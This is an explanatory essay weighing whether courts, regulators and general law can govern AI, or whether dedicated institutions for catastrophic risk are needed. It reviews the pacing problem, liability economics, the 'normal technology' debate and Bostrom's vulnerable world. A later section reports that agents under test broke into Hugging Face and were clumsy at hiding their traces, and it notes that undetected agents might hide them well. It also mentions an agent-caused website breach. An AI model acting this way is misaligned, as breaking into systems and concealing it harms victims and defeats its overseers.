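# Whether existing institutions can govern transformative technology or new ones are needed

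## The question and how cases can answer it

Societies govern technology through statutes, courts, public agencies and professional custom, most of which are older than the machines they cover. A judge applies the same law of negligence to a lorry driver and a drone operator, and one consumer regulator may check both toasters and telephones. For a few technologies, governments have created separate statutes, inspectors or treaties, and nuclear power is the standard example. Nuclear fission, genetic engineering and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI) have each raised the question of which approach suits a technology powerful enough to change how a whole society works.

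### Three answers to one question

The disagreement is narrower than it often sounds. Hardly anyone argues that courts should ignore a new technology or that every invention needs its own agency. Both sides could accept that the question is whether, for a given technology and kind of harm, existing institutions can keep the risk tolerable, and if not, whether changing them would be enough. People give three different answers.

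- Existing institutions suffice as they are. Judges and regulators extend old rules to new facts by interpretation and analogy, and the legislature need not act.
- Existing institutions suffice once adapted. A legislature amends a general statute, or gives a regulator more staff, wider powers or a right to demand information.
- New institutions are needed. Some harms call for a law, an agency or a treaty that governments create for that technology or that class of risk.

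One person can hold all three views for different harms. The categories also mix in practice, since a legislature can write a statute for a single technology and leave enforcement to an existing prosecutor. In AI policy, the literature review *Advanced AI Governance* sorts proposals in much the same way. Some use existing authorities, laws or institutions, while others would establish licensing regimes, pauses on development, or new domestic and international bodies.

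Lawyers have usually approached this question by asking whether a technology is exceptional. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) describes two camps. One says the technology is exceptional and needs new law, as in proposals for a federal robotics commission or an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee algorithms. The other says it is not exceptional and old rules will do. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way in 2013, when it treated a DNA swab of the mouth as the modern equivalent of fingerprinting. Crootof and Ard think both camps start with the wrong question, because every technology raises the same legal doubts about whether a rule applies, whether it still achieves its purpose, and which body has the authority and competence to decide.

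They also point out that waiting is not neutral. The people a technology harms must organise to change the rules if lawmakers permit it by default, while the people who profit from it must do so if lawmakers restrict it. These groups differ in size, concentration and political power, so the starting rule affects how likely anyone is to correct a mistake.

### Terms

Existing institutions are courts, general statutes, sector regulators, legislatures and civic bodies that nobody created for the technology in question. One example is a small claims court that hears a complaint about a boiler one day and a robot vacuum cleaner the next. Dedicated governance means laws, agencies or treaties that governments create for one technology or one class of catastrophic risk. Driving licences, for example, exist only because motor vehicles do.

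Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm so large or irreversible that society cannot compensate for it or learn from it. For example, a family can pay to repair the damage from a burst pipe and learn to insulate the pipes, but if a fire kills everyone in the house, no one in the family is left to recover or learn from it.

An ex ante rule, such as a licence, test or ban, applies before harm occurs. Ex post liability is legal responsibility that a court imposes afterwards, usually in a suit for damages. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) illustrates the difference with ordinary cases. A government could write permits and regulations for people who fell trees in their own gardens, but the threat of a lawsuit secures enough care at lower cost. A drug manufacturer, by contrast, must run tests before the FDA will license its product,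 and it remains liable to patients after the sale. A cement works beside a hospital may also face both a zoning ordinance and a nuisance suit.

Either side of the dispute can support ex ante rules or ex post liability. Zoning is an ex ante rule that existing local authorities apply to almost anything, while a liability statute for a single industry would be dedicated governance that works ex post. A court's success with one kind of injury therefore doesn't show that licences are unnecessary, and a licence does not always require a new agency.

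### Fast technology and late knowledge

The pacing problem is the gap between a technology and the law that governs it when the technology changes faster. In *What if law shaped technologies?* (2018), the European Parliamentary Research Service warned that older legal structures may be poorly suited to new kinds of dispute, and that the gaps are widening as technology speeds up.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that the best general-purpose AI systems, meaning those that can perform many kinds of task, improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. When the report came out in February 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year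 earlier.

A law can become outdated while legislators are still negotiating it. For instance, some governance schemes base a developer's duties on how much computing power went into training its model. But developers can now also improve a model's performance by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which is not included in a training threshold.

Even if lawmakers could legislate faster, they would still need to know what to enact. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules that come too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Their report makes no policy recommendations, and its account of the mismatch is compatible with either adapting old institutions or building new ones.

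The Collingridge dilemma is an older and more general form of the evidence dilemma. It is named after David Collingridge, whose book *The Social Control of Technology* appeared in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody understands its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, industries, habits and other technologies have developed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol, and by the time those problems were obvious, the car was very hard to change.

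The Collingridge dilemma overlaps with the pacing problem but is distinct from it. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), published on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, treats the dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. But a parliament that could legislate overnight would have no pacing problem, and in 1908 it still would not have known what to do about cars.

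Collingridge's remedy was to favour decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some forecast of what might go wrong. He also doubts that ignorance is as complete as the dilemma supposes. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, and many technologies fall somewhere in between. The remedy is also of limited use against catastrophic risk, where a mistake may be irreversible.

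The dilemma's severity varies a good deal in practice. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviewed several decades of environmental and safety regulation and found a better record than the dilemma would predict. New technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms. An unfamiliar factory process, for example, still emits pollutants that regulators know how to trace and limit. Civil aviation is harder to analyse, but competent organisations run it with standardised designs, and engineers build several layers of backup into the equipment, procedures and training.

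Regulators did worse when the mechanism of harm had yet to be discovered, as with chlorofluorocarbons, which chemists later found destroy ozone. They also struggle when the harm depends on how people respond to a product, as with smartphones and driving, or when one name covers a loose collection of capabilities. Parson puts artificial intelligence in this last group. He offers the grouping as an illustration rather than a taxonomy, based on his own reading of the cases.

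### Four tests

To contain a risk, an institution must have authority over the people who create the risk, find out what they are doing, act in time, and give them a reason to behave differently. Each requirement is a test we can apply to historical cases. An institution that fails even one of them may fail to prevent the harm.

The first question is whether any authority has jurisdiction. A technology can fall into a gap between two regulators' jurisdictions or under several regulators at once. Crootof and Ard treat uncertainty about who may decide as a separate problem from uncertainty about what the rule says. Borders make jurisdiction harder to settle because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a company may build an AI system in one country and cause harm with it in another, or move to avoid stricter rules.

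The test for knowledge is whether the authority can find out what is happening. AI developers disclose only part of what they know about their training data, safety problems and internal test results. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies hold internal systems more capable than those they release, so an outsider who examines the public product may not see what the most capable systems can do. Even full access would leave gaps, because current tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use.

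The timing test is whether the authority can act before irreversible harm occurs. Late action is common and often good enough. In Parson's example, again the car, regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up. He counts such late action as a success only if nothing collapses permanently in the meantime. A damages suit starts even later, after someone has suffered an injury.

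Whether sanctions change the actor's behaviour is the test of incentive, and here economists have worked out the logic in some detail. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations that should decide between lawsuits and safety regulation:

- who knows more about the risk;
- whether the injurer could pay for the harm;
- whether anyone would actually sue;
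- what each system costs to run.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he turned these into a formal model. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the size of the harm. Society does best when the firm chooses x to minimise x + p(x)h. If victims sue only with probability q, the firm instead minimises x + p(x)qh. A firm that could do 100 million dollars of harm and expects a suit half the time therefore takes the care that would suit a harm of 50 million. The full model also caps the firm's loss at its assets. This accounts for the judgment-proof problem, in which deterrence is weak because possible damages exceed what the wrongdoer can pay.

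A regulator avoids this dilution by requiring care directly. In Shavell's model, however, the regulator does not know how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm. Safe firms then spend too much on care and dangerous firms too little. Combining regulation with liability usually gives the best result, but liability adds nothing if the threat of a suit is weak enough.

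Kolstad and colleagues found a further weakness in lawsuits. Even a firm that expects victims to sue, and could pay them, may take too much or too little care if it cannot predict what standard a court will apply. They give genetic engineering as an example of a new technology where this uncertainty is great. These results are theoretical and have no data behind them. Both models also add the cost of harm to the cost of care, which works better for injuries that can be priced than for the loss of a society.

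The four tests help to choose among the three answers, but they don't settle the choice automatically. If an existing institution passes all four, that is a reason to leave it alone. If it fails in a way that an amendment could fix, for example because a regulator has no right to see a company's test results, the case favours adaptation. The case favours a new institution only if no plausible amendment would fix the failure, and the new institution has to pass the same tests. A treaty body without inspectors, for example, could fail the knowledge test as badly as any court.

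### What cases cannot show

Few technologies have carried a plausible risk of catastrophe, and they differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of the institutions around them. The cases are also not a random sample, because scholars tend to write about episodes that made headlines or changed the law. Dangers that an ordinary inspector quietly removed, or that passed by luck, may leave little trace.

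A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. A technology with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year would get through fifty years without one about 60% of the time. At 0.1% a year, the figure is about 95%. Fifty years without a catastrophe therefore shifts the odds between those two estimates toward the lower one by a factor of only about 1.6, although one risk is ten times the other. Parson likewise argues that a low death toll does not prove good management when the feared event is rare and enormous.

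Parson gives an example from physics. Before new particle accelerators began colliding heavy nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and at CERN near Geneva, a few experts thought the risk of destroying the Earth was serious enough to need formal assessment. Others thought it was remote or impossible. Assessors studied the risk, the experiments went ahead, and no disaster followed. He writes that one can see this as responsible management, or see the assessment as a ritual and the outcome as luck.

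The historical record has no cases of the most extreme outcome, because no society has studied a catastrophe that ended it. Any society able to look back over its history will find no such event, whether the danger was slight or severe.

Failures that stopped short of catastrophe are more informative. Civil aviation carefully tracks its non-fatal failures, and Parson thinks that experience with a range of failures gives a fair empirical basis for judging how well people manage such systems. Someone investigating such a failure can often establish who had authority, who knew what and when, and whether anyone acted differently as a result, even if the probability of catastrophe remains unknown.

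## The argument that existing institutions can absorb AI

In 1996 the US federal judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on the law of cyberspace that its subject made no more sense as a field than a "law of the horse". Courts decide many cases about horse sales, racing, kicks and veterinary care. But a lawyer who gathered these cases into one field would miss the principles of contract, property and tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) that decide them. Easterbrook thought a separate law of computers would have the same flaw. He also doubted that lawyers understood the technology well enough to write special rules for it.

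Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach* (1999). He argued that law is one of four constraints on behaviour, along with social norms, markets and what he called architecture, meaning the way a place or program is built. A ban on selling pornography to children works fairly well in a shop, because the shopkeeper can usually see who is a child. A website owner in the 1990s could not, so the same ban did much less online unless someone changed the software. Lessig's example establishes that a rule can stop working, even if its wording stays the same, when a technology removes something the rule depended on, but it doesn't establish that the internet needed its own regulator.

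Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, writes that the tort system adapted to the harms of cyberspace without being replaced, and she sees no evidence that it cannot do the same for AI. She accepts that courts may need to modify the standard of care for people who develop and use AI.

The law professor Simon Chesterman argued in Just Security, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, that "most laws can govern most AI use cases most of the time". For the gaps, he lists four options: stretch data protection law, write fixes sector by sector, pass one general AI statute, or regulate the computing hardware. He partly departs from the absorption view by also proposing an international agency, modelled on the one for atomic energy, to enforce bans on weaponised or uncontainable AI. His claim about existing laws therefore does not cover the cases that worry people who fear catastrophe. Companies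 and powerful states have the most leverage over AI, but he thinks they have the least interest in using that leverage.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument to those cases. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They expect surprises that nobody can forecast, so they think institutions will have to react nimbly.

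Their argument starts with how quickly AI changes society. They distinguish three stages: researchers invent AI methods, firms build products with them, and people and organisations slowly change how they work. AI has little effect on society, good or bad, until the last stage. In a survey of about 50 uses of prediction software in consequential decisions, such as those about criminal risk and child maltreatment, they found that most still relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old.

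Safety is a large part of the reason adoption is slow. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing the model could draw on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Experiences like this give hospitals reason to adopt AI slowly, and the FDA, which supervises medical devices as well as drugs, slows them further.

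Adoption is also shallow. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with electric motors, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners rearranged their buildings and workforces around them.

If they are right, the pacing problem is milder than it looks, because legislators need to keep up with the use of a technology rather than its invention. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique by a blogger who writes as oliviahelens, disputes the comparison. She argues that search engines, social media and smartphones spread in years, and that a survey of individuals does not capture how businesses use AI. She adds that slow adoption reflects the institutions and is weak evidence about the technology they are adopting.

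Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge a larger gap in their argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* An attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Slow diffusion gives a hospital regulator time, but it gives none to a power company whose attackers start using a new model on the day it comes out.

### Controls on consequential decisions

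Second, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if someone wants to give an AI system an important job, the system has to prove itself on minor tasks first. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. Financial controls and safety regulations are further safeguards.

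Competition could weaken these layers, since a careful firm may lose to a reckless one. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races are old and that regulators know how to stop them, as they did with steamboats, meatpacking and garment factories. Their main modern example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which they call the most safety-conscious of four companies, also did best commercially. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They believe that safety helped Waymo succeed. Four companies are too few to prove this, but Cruise's loss of its licence clearly shows that an existing authority can change which company wins.

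Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample. Social media companies compete just as hard, but neither markets nor regulators have restrained their recommendation algorithms much. People can usually tell what failed and whom to blame when a car crashes, while researchers still dispute what a content feed does to its users. Car regulators therefore pass the knowledge test, one of the four in the previous section, and regulators of content feeds fail it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble feeds.

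*AI is Not Normal Technology* challenges the premise that organisations wait for proof before adopting AI. It points out that the US armed forces already use AI widely, and that the Pentagon asked Anthropic, an AI developer, for unrestricted use of its best model for all lawful purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so the example doesn't refute their argument, but the exclusion omits some of the most consequential decisions a government makes. The paper also questions their claim that poor control is bad for business. A company that wants to reach superintelligence first may tolerate errors if tolerating them lets it move faster.

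### Speculative risk and probabilities of doom

Narayanan and Kapoor treat catastrophic misalignment differently from other dangers, calling it a "speculative risk". By misalignment they mean a system acting against the intent of its developer or user. They define a speculative risk as one where we do not know whether the true risk is zero, but could find out through research. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because the future is open and no measurement would settle it.

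Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should do the research, but should not base restrictions on estimates of the probability of doom. They reject the expected utility method, in which a policymaker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each policy and picks the policy with the highest total. Insurers can do this for cars because they have records of past accidents, and poker players can do it because they know the deck. Nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. *At a glance*, an index of Narayanan and Kapoor's work, lists a July 2024 essay on why these estimates are too unreliable for policy.

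They also argue on political grounds that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to build an AI model is such a restriction if the case for it rests on a disputed forecast. They want policymakers to prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind those measures turn out to be wrong.

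*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI resembles nuclear war more than the asteroid, because the outcome depends on billions of choices about deployment, on adversaries and on behaviour that nobody has seen yet. No single measurement will resolve the uncertainty. The paper adds that even a small probability of an enormous loss can justify action.

Multiplying the harm of a catastrophe by its probability requires a number that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has. If the probability could be one in a hundred or one in a million, the product varies by a factor of 10,000. But a government that declines to estimate the probability still takes a risk, because doing nothing also has consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that are good whether or not superintelligence is possible, which works as long as there are enough such policies. They admit that on some questions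 there are none. Openly released models, for example, help ordinary defenders but could also unleash a superintelligence, if one is possible. On such questions, officials have to decide whether they think it is.

The critique is stronger for biological weapons, because a human attacker could use AI to design a pathogen without the system acting on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor say this risk is real but disagree with the critics about where to control it.

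### Resilience or nonproliferation

For a general strategy, Narayanan and Kapoor borrow from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who describe four ways to govern a new technology:

- risk analysis, which estimates harms in advance and regulates accordingly;
- precaution, which restricts an activity before anyone has shown that it does harm;
- liability, which makes someone pay afterwards;
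- resilience, which prepares society to limit and recover from harm, whatever its source.

The first two approaches act before harm occurs, and Marchant and Stevens think they suit AI badly because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. Liability works better, but victims may struggle to prove causation, and fear of lawsuits may discourage useful development. Marchant and Stevens class resilience as an approach that acts after harm occurs, though Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of the work has to happen beforehand.

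An attacker can use AI to write a persuasive phishing email that steals an employee's password. The model has no way to distinguish this email from an advertisement, because the harmful purpose exists only in the attacker's wider plan. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore strengthen email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training rather than restrict what the model writes. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which also stops attackers who don't use AI.

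The alternative is nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain a dangerous capability. In AI it includes export controls on chips, mandatory licences for building powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would do damage, because if a few companies supplied every model, one flaw could affect every product built on them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. Few outsiders would have enough access to study the models' safety.

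Their list of resilience measures is long, and much of it would require legislation. It includes:

- transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems;
- compulsory reporting of adverse events;
- legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers;
- early warning systems;
- more technical expertise in government.

This is the second of the three answers in the previous section, that existing institutions suffice once adapted. Several of the proposed measures, however, come close to dedicated governance. A compulsory register of AI accidents, for example, would require a law specific to AI, even if an existing agency ran it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that the conclusions about resilience may hold despite its criticism. The dispute is mostly about whether resilience is enough.

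### Three marks of extraordinary intervention

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but rejects the same reasoning about safety. As Kapoor and Narayanan report his view, AI's dangerous abilities emerge without even the developers expecting them, so past technologies are a poor guide, and governments may need "extraordinary" powers to stop companies releasing certain products. He does not define the word. Kapoor and Narayanan propose three marks:

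- The intervention is precautionary. It restricts activity because of harm that people anticipate, before anyone has demonstrated it.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal procedures of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

Kapoor and Narayanan say an intervention can count as extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They don't rule out all such measures. They call US export controls on chips modest, and think that testing before release could give defenders useful time. But they estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months at most, so a government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict more and more. Nuclear nonproliferation,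 though costly, could at least rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium.

Kapoor and Narayanan support this with older scares. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit encryption software through export controls, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. In cybersecurity, companies responded to worms by paying people who reported flaws and by improving their software, without limiting access to computers. They admit that the transition was rough, and that for a time a fifteen-year-old could knock major websites offline. They also mention that terrorism with dynamite led the US to accept a lasting expansion of state surveillance. None of these cases plausibly threatened irreversible harm to a whole society, so they are better evidence about ordinary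 harm than about catastrophic risk.

The three marks describe how officials use power and have little to do with an institution's age. In *AI #175* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the US government had set a precedent that year for using export controls on an AI model and for ordering a model's removal on 90 minutes' notice. The model, Anthropic's Fable, became available again after a few weeks. If his account is right, officials used a body of law far older than language models to take an action with all three marks. A licensing statute that a legislature debated and passed would create dedicated governance but lack the third mark.

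Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience, the approach they favor, needs legislators, several agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies to act together, and they describe the US record on this as underwhelming. They blame decades of accumulated procedures and veto points. Nonproliferation appeals to politicians partly because one branch of government can impose it alone. The argument that existing institutions can absorb AI therefore relies on a capacity that its leading advocates find lacking in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. A new agency would also face this problem, because the same legislature would have to create and fund it.

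### What the authors conceded in September 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor revised some of their views in an essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also acknowledged that they had underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and so how quickly it could become capable in a single field such as cybersecurity.

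Narayanan and Kapoor's concession about development matters most for institutions. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise at deployment, and the controls they relied on apply mainly at that stage. The FDA examines a device before hospitals buy it, and a transport authority licenses a car before it carries passengers. Neither has an obvious reason to enter a laboratory where a company is testing a general-purpose model. Making hospitals more resilient does not close this gap in authority and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor now want standards for AI companies' internal governance, which they see as a key way to pace development.

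Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that much of their framework held up, particularly what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' misconduct became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely, so society had a warning before any disaster. This is real evidence for the hypothesis, since a theory of sudden takeover gives no reason to expect a series of clumsy break-ins first. But the known incidents are only those that were detected, so they would not include any agent that hid its traces well. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether companies will change their behaviour, and offer the answer as a test of their framework.

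Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's other predictions are also in doubt. In 2025 they expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a projection that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and a 2025 experiment in which a personalised GPT-4 usually beat human opponents in debate. The forecasting evidence is only a projection, and winning a debate is different from persuading someone to act against their own interest. Still, both count against the predictions, and Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in human control rests partly on AI having no large advantage in these skills.

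### Who would pay for an agent's mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor now say that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. Crooked Timber's *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’ results in a website breach* (2026), a response to a breach of Australia's public health insurance system, goes further. It notes that when phone networks failed and Australians could not reach emergency services, everyone blamed the companies, not the computers, and it argues that agents should be treated the same way. Either the person who typed the request or the company that made the agent is at fault, it argues, and if nobody can tell which, each should be liable for the full loss. The author expects this to slow the development of agents drastically, and welcomes that.

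*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, examines a hypothetical accident under negligence, where the victim must prove fault, and under strict liability, where fault is unnecessary. According to PPC Land's *Singapore maps who is liable when AI agents cause harm*, the paper found two difficulties. Even with all the facts, it may be unclear how to divide the blame among several companies, and often nobody can establish the facts at a reasonable cost or without exposing trade secrets. Joint liability deals with the first difficulty quite well but helps less with the second, because a victim must still show that an agent caused the loss.

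Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to adapt medieval English law on animals to AI. They would sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is responsible for them. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for the occasional mistake. A system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. Ownerless but mostly harmless systems are like foxes, which people tolerate. Wolves were dangerous and had no owner, so medieval England tried to eliminate them instead of relying on liability. Even this extension of old law therefore includes a category where compensation has no role.

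*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and 4,743 reports about them, and found that knowing who was responsible did not necessarily bring more accountability. The response depended heavily on who had built the system, who had suffered and how badly. Narayanan and Kapoor caution that the database draws on news reports, so it over-represents harms that journalists found interesting. If that bias matters here, it probably makes the result more discouraging, since companies have more reason to respond when the press covers a harm.

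### The deregulatory version

In September 2026 President Trump claimed that existing criminal and regulatory powers are enough to deal with AI. His claim sounds like Easterbrook's and belongs with the first of the three answers, that existing institutions suffice as they are. Most of the writers in this section take a different view. Lior would let courts change the standard of care, Chesterman wants new law for the gaps, and Narayanan and Kapoor call for liability rules, disclosure and reporting duties that US federal law lacked when they wrote. The writer at Crooked Timber relies on ordinary liability, but he wants courts to apply it so strictly that companies would have to abandon much of what makes agents useful.

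Institutions also need information to use their powers. A prosecutor with all the authority she needs may never learn what happened inside a laboratory, or may learn it only after the damage is done. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan noted that people on both sides of the AI debate wanted transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but that the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of them.

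In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the AI researcher Stephen Casper and two colleagues pointed out that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s also asked governments to wait for better evidence, and that this delayed regulation. Their criticism applies to anyone who would hold back new rules until harm is certain while letting companies withhold the evidence. It applies less to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want the law to make companies produce that evidence. Casper and his colleagues want the same, and would make it the first objective of regulation.

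## The argument for institutions dedicated to catastrophic risk

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause visible trouble before it causes a disaster, and they hope that society will react in time. People who want institutions built for catastrophic risk think this is too much to rely on. Their argument has four premises, which correspond to the tests of timing, incentive, authority and knowledge:

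- Trial and error fails when the first error is irreversible.
- Liability fails to deter when the possible harm exceeds what the wrongdoer owns.
- One state cannot bind the others.
- Public bodies lack the information that developers hold.

Even if all four are true, a new institution still has to do better than an amended old one.

### Irreversible errors

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

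In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a metal object and some glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept such an easy method secret for long, because he would have had to tell his colleagues why they should stop publishing. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have tried to guess why. Punishment would not have deterred everyone either, since some people would destroy a city even if they died doing it. If one person in a million is like that, there are 8,000 of them in a world of 8 billion.

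Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

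- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts.
- No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would choose destruction even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

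Bostrom doubts that governments would move fast enough if they waited until a black ball came into view. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that they might annihilate each other, and they could have reduced the danger by scrapping most of their weapons, but decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A treaty takes years to negotiate, while a dangerous biological discovery might leave only days or hours between publication and misuse.

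This shows that waiting could be disastrous, but it doesn't show that AI is a black ball. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step from an initial failure to a permanent loss needs separate evidence. A regional war or a financial collapse does not by itself lead to extinction, because people live in many places and can adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

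Experts take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, in which they read one another's reasons and could change their answers. On average, the panel estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk if governments and organisations took no further precautions. With practical precautions, the estimate stayed above 10% for five kinds.

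But the survey counted any financial loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that in 2005, and the United States recovered. The estimates therefore cover many events that society could compensate for and learn from. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about such numbers.

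### Surveillance and emergency powers

Bostrom's remedy goes far beyond an AI agency. He thinks that protecting the world against most black balls would require each state to be able to stop almost anyone from carrying out a highly illegal act, and some global authority to settle the gravest conflicts between states. He imagines everyone wearing a device around their neck with cameras and microphones. Software would flag suspicious behaviour, and an officer would watch the recording and decide whether to send the police. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

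*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a system would probably do more harm than good even if we knew a black ball was coming. A state that watches everyone does not need to prevent pandemics to stay rich and powerful, and it might even start them. Vaccines and protective equipment can reduce the danger without giving anyone so much power.

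Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, people might never get the chance to try an alternative. He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers. He also suggests narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. These would protect against fewer threats, but they are much closer to what most advocates of dedicated governance propose.

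Another fear is that governments will introduce powers for an emergency and never give them up. Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, and admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He would reduce the danger by requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone could use it. He also argues that a system designed in calm times may be less dangerous than one a frightened government builds after an attack.

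That is a good reason to settle the limits of emergency powers early. A legislature can restrict a power to a few data centres, let companies challenge its use in court, and make it expire unless lawmakers renew it. Such limits are much easier to write and check for a handful of companies than for a system that watches everyone.

### Harm larger than the firm

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why liability fails when the harm is very large. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because they cannot lose more than they have. A power company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even if the plant is not worth the risk to society, and might then spend too little on safety.

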